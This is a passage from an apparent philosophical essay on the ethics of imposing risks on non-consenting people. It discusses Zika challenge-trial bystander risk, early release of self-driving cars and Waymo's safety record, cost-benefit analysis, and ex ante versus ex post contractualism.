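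They were more worried about the volunteers' sexual partners and any children those partners might conceive. In an American registry of infected pregnant women, 6 percent of the babies had birth defects, rising to 11 percent when the mother was infected in the first three months of pregnancy. A Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42 percent. Most challenge trials confine volunteers for no more than ten days, but nobody knew how long a volunteer would remain infectious. One woman caught the virus from her partner at least 34 days after his infection, and researchers had found it in another man's semen after 93 days.

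The committee decided that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to "near-zero". It argued partly that malaria and dengue trials already achieve this by isolating volunteers until they test negative. That shows what is possible in other trials, but not that a trial which can't match them is wrong. The committee's stronger argument is that bystanders generally cannot know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. So researchers may not impose on a volunteer's neighbour anything like the chance of paralysis, about 1 or 2 in 10,000, that the volunteer may accept for herself.

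This limit is much stricter than a comparison of expected harms would require. In an IRB Advisor interview, *Researcher: Human Infection Trials for Zika Could Be Safely Performed*, Anna Durbin, an investigator who supported the trial, argued that sexual transmission was uncommon. More than 40,000 cases in travellers had led to about 40 known cases in partners, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 20 infected men would infect 0.02 partners on average. Even if every one of those partners was in early pregnancy, about 0.002 babies would have birth defects, based on the American figure of 11 percent. The true transmission rate may have been higher, because most infections cause no symptoms and doctors would therefore have missed many infected partners. Even at ten times the rate, there would be one affected baby for every 45 such trials. This leaves out the chance of a local outbreak, which researchers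 can nearly eliminate by working where the relevant mosquitoes do not live. If the trial had been likely to bring a vaccine forward by even a month during a large epidemic, the expected benefit would probably have far exceeded the expected harm to bystanders.

Shah and colleagues doubted that a challenge trial would bring a vaccine forward. They had seen no sign that drug companies or regulators would wait for the results before starting ordinary field trials. The record from other diseases was mixed. A challenge trial shortened the development of one dengue vaccine by an estimated 18 months, but another dengue vaccine reached large trials without one, and a malaria vaccine that looked promising in challenge trials did less well in the field. The committee was questioning the delay argument's first premise, that waiting would lead to more deaths, and its fourth, that no safer option would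 be enough.

It is less clear whether the near-zero limit applies regardless of how large the benefit is. The committee also wrote that if Zika spread out of control in many more regions, the threat might justify "extraordinary risks in research". That is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit for bystanders, unless the committee meant that only volunteers could take those risks.

Protecting bystanders also burdens the volunteers. People in medical studies normally have the right to leave at any time, but an infected volunteer who leaves might infect others. The committee proposed letting volunteers withdraw from the research but keeping them in isolation if necessary. It also suggested enrolling only women. The main danger is to a fetus, and researchers can test a female volunteer for pregnancy and get her own consent, while a male volunteer's partner may not know that the study exists.

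Some researchers were angry about the verdict, and one told the *New York Times* that it had "slammed the door on progress". Two of the committee's members, Franklin Miller and Anne Lyerly, replied in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika* that this assumes the trial would have produced progress, which was the point in dispute. They were right about that, but later events gave the researchers a better argument. The committee had said the strongest reason for a challenge trial would be a fading epidemic that made field trials impractical, and that is what happened. Developing a safe way to infect volunteers takes years, so researchers who wait for field trials to fail before starting will not be ready to run a challenge trial.

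A trial eventually went ahead with the kind of precautions the committee had discussed. According to Reuters' *Scientists infect volunteers with Zika in hunt for vaccines, treatments*, Durbin's team at Johns Hopkins reported in 2023 that it had infected 20 women, none of them pregnant. The women stayed in an inpatient unit until they were free of the virus and agreed to use birth control for two months. All had mild illness. The team planned to study men next. *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a later meeting report, describes both strains of the virus as well tolerated in women and men. We can't tell whether anyone went without a vaccine because of the years of waiting, but the outcome shows that a safer design was possible.

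The committee had to work out its own limit because American rules, as *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out, set no specific limit on the risks researchers may impose on non-participants. Nor do they require non-participants' consent. The paper cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of participants and bystanders. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) addressed the gap in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, published in *Science*. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Shah explained that review boards have a duty to protect only research subjects, so for bystanders "no one is on the hook". Her group proposed that funding agencies identify studies with substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and refer them to a panel that would publish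 its opinion. That would make someone responsible for the decision, but the panel would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

There may be a reason to treat research subjects and bystanders differently. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that researchers use their subjects as a means to an end, so they normally need subjects' consent before exposing them to substantial risk. Researchers don't use bystanders in this way, since the study would go just as well without them. If Walen is right, it can sometimes be permissible to put bystanders at risk without their consent. But this difference doesn't reduce the harm to a child born with brain damage, so it is a poor reason to set no limit on the risk to bystanders.

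### The case for imperfect self-driving cars

Self-driving cars raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Passengers choose to ride in them, but the cars also expose pedestrians to risk without their consent, and some of those pedestrians will never ride in one.

The best-known version of the argument against delaying self-driving cars is in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, an American research institute. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They modeled 500 scenarios that varied when the cars would arrive, how quickly people would adopt them and how fast they would improve. Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over shorter periods, early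 release saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

It may seem surprising that such a small improvement could matter so much. The number of deaths that the cars prevent each year is roughly

deaths prevented = total road deaths × share of miles the cars drive × how much safer they are

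About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. If self-driving cars covered a tenth of all miles and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent 352 deaths a year (35,200 × 0.1 × 0.1). Over ten years, they would save about 3,500 people, which is worthwhile but far fewer than half a million.

The large estimates of lives saved depend on self-driving cars improving through use. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that cars that are on the road sooner can also improve sooner. Suppose that, because of early release, self-driving cars cover half of all miles and are 90 percent safer ten years sooner than they otherwise would be. That would save 35,200 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 15,840 lives in each of those years, or about 158,000 in total. In this example, almost all of the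 benefit of releasing mediocre cars comes from the improved cars that follow.

The argument for early release depends on how much it improves the cars later. If engineers could learn as much from simulations and from test cars with a human ready to take over, early release would gain much less. It could even backfire if a few terrible crashes turned the public against the cars. But if the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day, waiting can save more lives only if early release holds back the technology or its adoption. RAND's conclusion is therefore plausible, even to someone who doubts its largest estimates.

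It is harder to know whether the cars are 10 percent safer. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the 271 million miles its cars had driven by June 2026. Cars that were 10 percent safer would have had about 52. A count of that size randomly varies by seven or eight crashes either way, so even after all those miles nobody could be confident that such cars were better than human drivers at avoiding serious crashes. A regulator who follows the 10 percent rule has to rely on tests and less serious crashes, and could easily approve cars that are slightly less safe than human drivers.

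RAND's comparison also uses total deaths, which can fall while the danger to people outside the car rises. Suppose pedestrians make up a sixth of road deaths, and a new car kills 10 percent more pedestrians but 14 percent fewer other people. Total deaths would fall by 10 percent, so the car would pass the test. The pedestrians would be in the same position as the exposed people in NARROW.

### What has happened to people on foot

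So far, driverless cars appear to have made pedestrians much safer. Waymo compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The table shows the figures for people outside cars. The last column, calculated from them, gives the share of Waymo's miles that must replace human driving for each group to be no worse off.

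| Group injured | Crashes expected with human drivers | Crashes with Waymo cars | Reduction | Break-even share of miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 8% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 14% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 19% |

Waymo produced these figures itself, and they depend on estimates of human driving. Many human crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human numbers on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and the reduction falls from 93 to 89 percent. For all injury crashes, the reduction falls from 82 to 74 percent, so the adjustment does not explain the result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study of about 50 million driverless miles by an institute that American car insurers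 fund, also found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers.

However, Waymo's record doesn't test RAND's advice to release cars that are only slightly safer. If injury crashes are a fair guide to deaths, Waymo's cars would now pass the 75 percent threshold, and they might also pass it when only pedestrians are counted. The record supports driverless cars as good as these, but it doesn't show how pedestrians would have fared with a fleet of cars that were 10 percent safer.

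A pedestrian who never rides in a Waymo gets none of the convenience, but she can share in the benefit the delay argument appeals to, which is lives saved. If a driverless car replaces a human driver on her street, her own risk falls. Like the people in SHARED, she then faces a new danger but is safer overall.

This holds only if driverless miles replace enough human-driven ones. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and taxis drive empty between rides. With Waymo's present safety record, pedestrians gain if more than about 8 percent of its miles replace human driving, which is very likely. With a car that is only 10 percent safer than human drivers, more than 90 percent of its miles would have to replace human driving. If such cars replaced private cars and drove empty for a fifth of their miles, they would make pedestrians worse off. The claim that pedestrians share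 in the benefit is therefore strong for very safe cars but weak for the barely safer cars that RAND would have released.

Even when people benefit on average, some may also not gain. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year.

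These incidents don't contradict the good results on city streets, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. But a car's ability to detect pedestrians at crossings does little to protect a worker repairing a freeway behind a row of cones if the same car sometimes drives through the cones. Human drivers also enter construction zones, and without comparing the rates, nobody can say whether the worker's risk went up or down. If it went up, he did not benefit from the freeway service, even though most pedestrians were benefiting from the fleet as a whole. California responded by keeping the cars on city streets, where the evidence for them is good, and removing them from the roads where the problems had occurred. That kept most of the benefit and removed much of the suspected risk, an option that the agency in the early-release case does not have.

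### Where the limits agree and where they differ

| Practice | Who can refuse | Limit on the risk | Can a larger benefit to others raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on children without direct benefit | The parents, and the child if she is old enough | Minimal risk, or a minor increase if the study concerns her own condition | Yes, if the head of HHS approves |
| Research that endangers bystanders | Often nobody | None specified in US rules; near-zero in the Zika review | Unclear |
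| Driverless cars on public roads | Nobody on the street | No fixed number, but regulators can restrict cars that they judge hazardous | Yes, if RAND's reasoning is right |

In all three practices, the people in charge look for a less dangerous way to get the benefit before they accept the risk. The Zika committee asked whether field trials would suffice, and California removed the cars only from freeways. The people in charge also consider particular groups of exposed people, not just the total. RAND's argument comes closest to relying on the total alone, and it is most convincing when the cars also make each pedestrian safer.

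The practices differ most in how they use everyday risk. In research on children, it limits how much danger a researcher may add. On the roads, it is a danger that people already face and that better cars can reduce. Taking blood from a healthy child does not make the rest of her day safer, whereas replacing a careless driver makes a pedestrian's walk home safer. Waymo's record therefore supports early release in cases like SHARED, where the exposed people are better off overall, but not in NARROW or WIDE, where they only lose.

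Research and public release also differ in scale. Suppose a review board allowed a study that gave each of 200 children a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths would be 0.002, so almost certainly no child would die. The early release exposes a million people to the same individual risk, and about ten will die. A ceiling on individual risk would allow both or neither. Anyone who would allow the study but not the release must think the number of people exposed also matters, or that a parent's permission makes the difference.

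## Does a larger expected benefit settle the matter?

The simplest way to decide the early-release case is to count deaths. 100 people die if the agency waits, and 10 die if it releases the treatment now. An *aggregationist* thinks we may add up different people's gains and losses and choose the option with the best total. She would release the treatment in SHARED, NARROW and WIDE, because the totals are the same in all three. She accepts the fifth premise of the delay argument, so she does not mind that the people in danger may be different from the people who gain.

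### Choosing by expected value

When outcomes are uncertain, aggregationists usually multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the option's *expected value*:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

If each death counts as −1, the deaths that the early release causes have an expected value of −10. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all million exposed people at once has the same expected value (1/100,000 × −1,000,000), so someone who cares only about expected deaths must be indifferent between the two.

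The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* observes that many people worry more about plane crashes than about car accidents, which are likelier but kill fewer people at once. Expected-value reasoning rules out giving large disasters this extra priority. Some critics see that as a defect, while others see it as a protection against excessive caution. An aggregationist could reply that a disaster that wipes out a town is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, and assign it a lower value. This would not change her verdict on the early release, which carries no risk of a disaster on that scale.

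People's instincts about risk are unreliable, which is one reason to trust the arithmetic. Erman and Möller describe an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis, the usual form of this reasoning in government, corrects common mistakes about risk. Overlooking the people who die waiting for a drug would be one such mistake. The philosopher Andreas Christiansen accepts that the method can correct false beliefs and draw attention to neglected costs, but denies that this justifies the method as a whole. He seems to be right, because Sunstein's argument gives officials a reason to count the 100 people who die waiting, but someone who counts them can still deny that saving them makes it permissible to kill ten others.

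### What a small risk is worth in money

Cost-benefit analysis expresses every effect of a policy in money, so that analysts can compare deaths with other costs. They value deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small improvements in safety. In an example from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

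The US health department, which oversees the FDA, uses a central value of $13.6 million per statistical life (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025*, 2025). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a similar figure, $14.2 million for 2025.

Most policies make some people worse off, so economists needed a reason to approve a policy when only the total improves. *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Zerbe, 2023) describes how they arrived at one. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could scientifically compare one person's happiness with another's. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that seemed to avoid the comparison, and John Hicks supported it. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Econlib gives the example of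 a dam that floods farmland to provide electricity for nearby towns. The dam passes if the townspeople would gain enough to pay for it, cover the farmers' losses and still be better off. Kaldor thought politicians should decide whether the losers were actually compensated.

The early release passes this test in all three versions. At $13.6 million per statistical life, a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is worth $136.

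| Version | Value of the benefit to each beneficiary | Value of the risk to each exposed person | What compensation would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARED | $1,360 | $136, borne by the same person | None needed: everyone is $1,224 better off |
| NARROW | $1,360 | $136 | Each beneficiary pays $136 and is still $1,224 better off |
| WIDE | $13.60 | $136 | Each beneficiary pays $1.36 and is still $12.24 better off |

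These figures are based on the assumption that people would accept a new risk for the same sum they would pay to remove an old one. Zerbe points out that people often demand considerably more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it, and that analysts often ignore the difference. For the release to fail the test, the exposed people would have to demand an average of $1,360 each, more than ten times as much. It would also fail if a few people refused the risk at any price, but an analyst who works with averages would miss them.

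### The people who die waiting

The exposed people can object that they never agreed to the risk. The *symmetry argument* against this objection is that the 100 people who would die during a delay never agreed to wait, either, and they are as real as the people a release would kill. The agency must either release the treatment or delay it, and each choice will lead to deaths among people who did not consent. A rule against every such choice would forbid both.

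In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A government can stop a deadly pathogen in one of two ways. In the first, a Florida man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg. The second will spread dust over forty million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has an undetected genetic vulnerability. Each Californian seems to face only a one-in-forty-million risk, but Otsuka thinks the government should choose the first option. Under the second, a particular person will die, and only our lack of information prevents us from naming them. The same is true of the 100 who die waiting for a treatment and the ten who die from it, so anonymity does not make either group matter less.

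A variation on the early-release case also supports the symmetry argument. Suppose the treatment is already on sale, and the agency is considering suspending it for a year to make it safer. Suspending it would prevent 10 deaths but lead to 100 others. Many people would think this a terrible decision. But anyone who thinks the 10 deaths make the release wrong should probably also want the treatment suspended, since keeping it on sale exposes the same people to the same risk. Otherwise, they have to explain why it matters so much whether sales have already begun.

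The argument means that the agency cannot avoid responsibility by waiting. The two options may still differ in a morally important way, because the release kills people and the delay only fails to save them.

### Losing once and winning often

Someone who loses from one policy may still gain overall if the government chooses every policy by the same rule. In a 2009 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan says many economists have argued that if we always adopt policies whose benefits exceed their costs, each person's gains should eventually outweigh their losses. This argument is promising for an aggregationist because it appeals to each person's interests and not just to the total benefit.

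Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, tested the argument with computer simulations. They generated sets of up to 100 public projects, each with total benefits greater than its costs. They chose the beneficiaries at random and divided the costs roughly as the US income tax does. After about 20 projects, around 90 percent of people were better off overall. The share did not rise much further because the top tenth of earners paid about 70 percent of the costs. When everyone paid equally, nearly everyone was better off. Even when the government made mistakes and 40 percent of the projects cost more than they were worth, an average of 78 percent of people were better off.

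The same reasoning works for risks of death. Suppose a population of two million faces 20 decisions like NARROW, and each time chance determines which half is exposed and which half benefits. Benefiting once helps a person ten times as much as being exposed once harms her, so she comes out ahead if she benefits at least twice. The chance that she benefits fewer than two times is about 1 in 50,000. In 20 decisions like WIDE, with a million people out of 101 million exposed each time, a person comes out behind if she is exposed more than once. That happens to about 1.7 percent of people. Before the first decision, almost everyone would have a selfish reason to want the agency to release the treatments.

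However, a better chance of survival is no use to someone who has already died. Caplan makes the related point in *Everyone Gains*, on his blog Bet On It, that even if a change would eventually make every survivor better off, some of the people who lose at first will not live long enough to benefit. A farmer who loses a field to a dam can benefit from the next project, but someone killed by the first early release gets nothing from the other nineteen, even if the rule had been a good bet for her.

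A series of such policies is not a good bet for everyone. Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that real governments do not distribute benefits at random. When they made past winners more likely to win again, fewer people came out ahead, and the results varied much more. In 20 decisions like NARROW, someone with only a 5 percent chance of benefiting each time would have about a 74 percent chance of coming out behind. Someone who is exposed every time would gain nothing, and each added policy would increase her risk, even though it strengthens the argument for most people. After 20 decisions, her total risk of death would be about 1 in 5,000, which amounts to about 200 deaths in a group of a million such people.

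Some real groups may be in this position. In *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Coplan (2018) discusses decisions not to regulate pollution because regulation would cost too much. The owners of the polluting sites save money, while people downwind, who are often poorer, suffer harm to their health. If a government repeatedly makes such decisions about the same places, the residents cannot expect their losses and gains to even out.

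Zerbe and Scott suggest that governments could review past projects and choose later ones that help earlier losers. This would make the argument more convincing to people who survive the earlier policies. But to help earlier losers, a government would sometimes have to pass over the policy that saves the most lives, so it would no longer be choosing by the total alone.

### One man's agony and millions of viewers

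A person who has a painful operation to avoid worse pain later makes a sensible trade, because she both suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Critics say that aggregationists treat society as if it were a single person making such a trade. Steuwer associates this objection, the *separateness of persons*, with philosophers including John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel. The comparison fits SHARED but not NARROW, where the risk and the benefit go to different people. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson therefore calls it a myth that we should decide about risks by weighing total risk against total benefit.

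The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example of how adding up benefits and harms can go wrong. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to help him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Suppose his suffering is a million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football. If five million people are watching, adding up the losses implies that we should leave him there. Even if his pain were worse, a large enough audience would still outweigh it. Yet almost everyone thinks we should rescue him, however many people are watching.

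The example also casts doubt on the compensation test. If each of the five million viewers would pay a dollar to keep watching, and Jones would accept $5 million for another fifteen minutes of shocks, leaving him there might pass the test. But if nobody pays him, he suffers the shocks and gets nothing in return. Likewise, if the beneficiaries in NARROW could have paid an exposed person $136 but didn't, she is no safer or richer.

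Zerbe and Scott say that in practice the winners from a project almost never compensate the losers, and that finding the losers and measuring their losses often costs more than the project's net benefit. *In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion* (Mukoyama, 2023) argues that people could sometimes arrange their own compensation by buying a security that pays out if a harmful policy goes ahead. In its example, everyone starts with 5 units of goods, and an unlikely policy would give the winners 11 more and take 1 from the losers. If the two groups trade beforehand, both end up with about 10 if the policy goes ahead. But Mukoyama accepts that some losers, such as unemployed people facing benefit cuts, probably couldn't make such a trade. If the policy kills someone, the money can only go to her family.

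### Death against death

An aggregationist can reply that the transmitter-room example is too different from the early-release case. Each viewer would lose fifteen minutes of football, while each of the 100 people who die waiting loses their life. We can deny that minor disappointments add up to something worse than a man's agony and still think that 100 deaths are worse than ten.

Scanlon now accepts that numbers can matter. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes him as saying in 2002 that the part of his book about aggregation "seemed to me least satisfactory". Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says that it was a mistake to rule out adding up different people's claims altogether. He imagines a rescuer who can save either four strangers on one rock or three on another. Each of the seven has an equally strong reason to want to be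 saved. The reasons of three people in the larger group balance those of the three in the smaller group, which leaves the fourth person's reason unopposed, so the rescuer should save the four.

Scanlon still thinks we should rescue Jones, because the viewers' enjoyment is not a relevant consideration when a man is in agony. It is relevant to other decisions, so a television company scheduling a transmitter shutdown for routine maintenance should consider how many people will be watching. Letting relevance depend on the decision seems a reasonable way to avoid leaving Jones in agony without ignoring how many lives are at stake.

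On Scanlon's reasoning, ten of the people who die waiting in the early-release case would counterbalance the ten who die from the release, leaving 90 people with an unopposed claim to be saved. But the rescuer in the boat doesn't kill the three people he leaves behind, so the comparison holds only if killing is no worse than failing to save. Scanlon also limits his argument to cases where the losses on each side are equivalent. The losses are equivalent ex post, because every victim dies. Ex ante, however, nobody in WIDE faces certain death, and each exposed person has ten times as much at stake as each beneficiary. The aggregationist then has to add up 100 million one-in-a-million chances of survival to outweigh the larger risks to the exposed people, and critics who allow only sufficiently serious claims to be added together may not accept that sum.

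## Can the risk be justified to each person who is exposed?

An aggregationist can tell an exposed person in NARROW that the release will probably prevent 90 more deaths than it causes. She may reply that her life is not one of those saved, and that other people's gains don't make the risk any better for her. *Contractualists* take this reply seriously because they hold that an act is right only if we can justify it to each affected person individually.

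T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from looking for principles that everyone would agree to. A generous person might agree to bear a burden she could reasonably have refused, so her agreement would not show that the principle treats her fairly.

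### Comparing claims one at a time

Scanlon limits what counts as a reasonable rejection. People can object only on their own behalf, so nobody may appeal to the total benefit or to the number of people on her side. A person also cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

Together these limits give a procedure in which we find the strongest claim any one person has against each option, then choose the option for which that claim is weakest. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives a case in which we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of people a mild headache. No one with a headache has a claim as strong as Ann's, so we should save her, even if the alternative would spare a billion people.

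The claims are those that anyone in a typical position would have, such as someone who loses a leg, and they do not depend on a particular person's peculiarities. For example, a man who fears needles more than death cannot veto vaccination on that basis.

### A vaccine that will almost certainly kill someone

The procedure is easy to follow when we know what will happen to each person. Suppose instead that a disease never kills but leaves one child in a hundred with a permanent limp. A vaccine prevents the disease but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child who receives it. If a government vaccinates ten million children, it should expect to prevent 100,000 limps and kill ten children. The chance that at least one child dies is above 99.99 percent.

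On an ex post view, the strongest claim against vaccination is that of a child who dies from it, and the strongest claim against doing nothing is that of a child left with a limp. Death is much worse than a limp, so on this view the vaccination is wrong, even if it prevents ten million limps. On an ex ante view, each child faces either a 1-in-100 chance of a limp without the vaccine or a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of death with it. Unless death is at least 10,000 times as bad as a limp, the vaccine improves every child's prospects, and no child has a claim against it.

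Most people think such a vaccination campaign is permissible, which favours the ex ante view. But there is also a strong argument for the ex post view. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) retells an example from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. If the mine stays, it will certainly injure one labourer, and the injury will be ten times as bad as your pneumonia.

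Ex ante, each labourer has a 1 percent chance of an injury as bad as ten pneumonias, so each has a claim worth a tenth of a pneumonia. Your claim to stay in bed is ten times as strong as any of theirs, so you may leave the mine where it is. If only five labourers were going out, each would have a 20 percent chance of injury and a claim worth two pneumonias, and you would have to get up, although the mine injures exactly one person in both cases. Reibetanz concludes that when we know somebody will suffer a harm, we should count that person's claim in full, "even if we cannot identify the person in advance".

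Risk is hard to justify to each person because many ordinary activities will foreseeably kill someone. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that contractualism would be extremely demanding in any world we could realistically bring about. She applies this to activities such as air travel in a passage that Morgan-Knapp (2015) quotes in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*. Each traveller would lose less by giving up flying than a person on the ground would lose by being killed, so contractualism would require us to give it up, even if similar sacrifices severely impoverished millions of lives. Suikkanen, citing Sune Holm and Aaron James, answers that activities like aviation also save lives. This helps to justify air ambulances, but it is a poor defence of holiday flights.

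The ex post view also gives too much weight to who makes the decision. Steuwer imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water with a chemical. The chemical gives each of 40 million people an independent 1-in-40-million chance of death. For the whole state, the chance that somebody dies is about 63 percent, so the ex post claim against the chemical is much stronger than anyone's claim to keep a finger. In a county of 450,000 people, the chance is only about 1 percent, which may be too small to outweigh the loss of a finger. So each county could permissibly treat its own water, while the state could not treat all of it, even though every resident would face the same risk either way.

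### Judging by each person's prospects

Several contractualists have therefore adopted the ex ante view. James defends it using the example of ambulances, which may break traffic rules even though this puts everyone in some extra danger. Each of us may need an ambulance one day, so the exemption is a good bet for each of us, and this justification doesn't depend on how many lives it saves in total. Rahul Kumar defends air travel on similar grounds, provided that airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure.

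*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) gives the fullest defence. Frick imagines that a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The risky vaccine gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed, but if it fails, the child dies. The risks are independent, so we should expect about 1,000 deaths.

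Frick starts with one child, whom Rüger names Ann. In Rüger's figures, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, so the safe vaccine is worth 8 to Ann and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine. Adding a second or third child in the same position creates no conflict, because the risky vaccine is better for each of them too. Even with a million children, we can tell each one, including those who die, that we did what was best for her given what we knew.

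On these figures, the risky vaccine would still be the better bet with a 19 percent chance of failing. Few parents would accept that risk, so 8 is probably too low a value for life with a paralysed leg. But Frick's argument depends only on the much weaker assumption that paralysis in one leg is more than a thousandth as bad as death.

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to permit terrible policies, such as picking a few citizens at random and forcing them to take part in painful medical experiments. Before the draw, such a policy could be a good bet for everyone. Frick replies that we must be able to justify each stage of a policy at the time we carry it out. Once the government has drawn the names, the experiment is a terrible prospect for each person chosen, and the researcher cannot justify it to them. The risky vaccine passes this test because it is still a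 good bet for each child when the nurse gives the injection. According to Rüger and Morgan-Knapp, Scanlon has since moved towards the ex ante view, partly because of Frick's work.

### When nobody knows who will die

Rüger objects that the ex ante view brings back aggregation. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of heavy glass, slightly disfiguring the people inside. Life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5 on the same scale from 0 to 10.

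If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will say you should protect her, because her life matters more than anyone's disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque, neither you nor the hostages know who is where, and each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore implies that you should let him kill the person in the ordinary box to save 25 people from a minor disfigurement.

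This is no accident of the figures. When each of *n* people is equally likely to end up in any of *n* positions, worth *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, everyone's expected well-being is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*

When everyone has the same prospects, each person's expected outcome is the total divided by the number of people, so the option with the best total is also the best for each person. In Rüger's example, the ex ante view implies that the person in the ordinary box should be protected if there are fewer than 20 other hostages and sacrificed if there are more. Frick describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating, since the numbers matter only by changing each person's odds. That is a fair account of the reasoning, and the hostages would choose the same way. But under the ex ante view, people are protected from being sacrificed to the total only when their prospects differ.

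Rüger also doubts that our ignorance should matter so much. Suppose a third vaccine is certain to save 999,000 of the million children unharmed and certain to fail for the other 1,000, whose names we know from a genetic test. Frick would reject this vaccine, because each of those 1,000 has a claim against certain death. If a computer failure then destroys the test results, the same 1,000 children will die, but each child's chance of being among them is now 1 in 1,000, and Frick has to accept the vaccine. It is hard to believe that losing a file could make the vaccine acceptable. Frick does allow that we need not run a very expensive test to find out who is at risk, which suggests that we should run a cheap one. That requirement would stop officials from staying ignorant on purpose, but they could still use the vaccine if the results were lost by accident.

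Steuwer's solution is to separate victims who are *doomed* from victims who are *luckless*. A person with a hidden genetic trait that makes a vaccine fatal to her is doomed, whether or not anyone knows she has it. She has a claim against certain death, even if we can describe her only as "the person with the trait". If a vaccine kills through a truly random mutation, nobody is doomed beforehand, and the person who dies is luckless. She faced the same small risk as everyone else, and her claim is only as strong as that risk.

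This deals with the lost file, since the 1,000 children are doomed whether or not we have their names. But it makes the permissibility of a vaccine depend on how its side effects arise. In SHARED, suppose ten people have a trait that makes the treatment fatal, while the disease strikes purely by chance. Each of the ten has a claim against certain death, and everyone else has a claim to a small improvement in her odds. Steuwer's view would then forbid the release, although it saves ten times as many people as it kills and everyone would have chosen it. If nothing in biology is truly random, every victim is doomed, and the view becomes about as strict as the ex post view. Steuwer accepts that the mechanism matters, but this seems a serious drawback in a policy on vaccines.

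Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but adds a claim against the risk itself. He borrows an example from Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), in which Jones plays Russian roulette with a gun pointed at Smith. Smith can object to having been put in danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and can also object to being shot if it does. On Suikkanen's view, a person's claim therefore combines the harm she suffers with the risk she had to live under.

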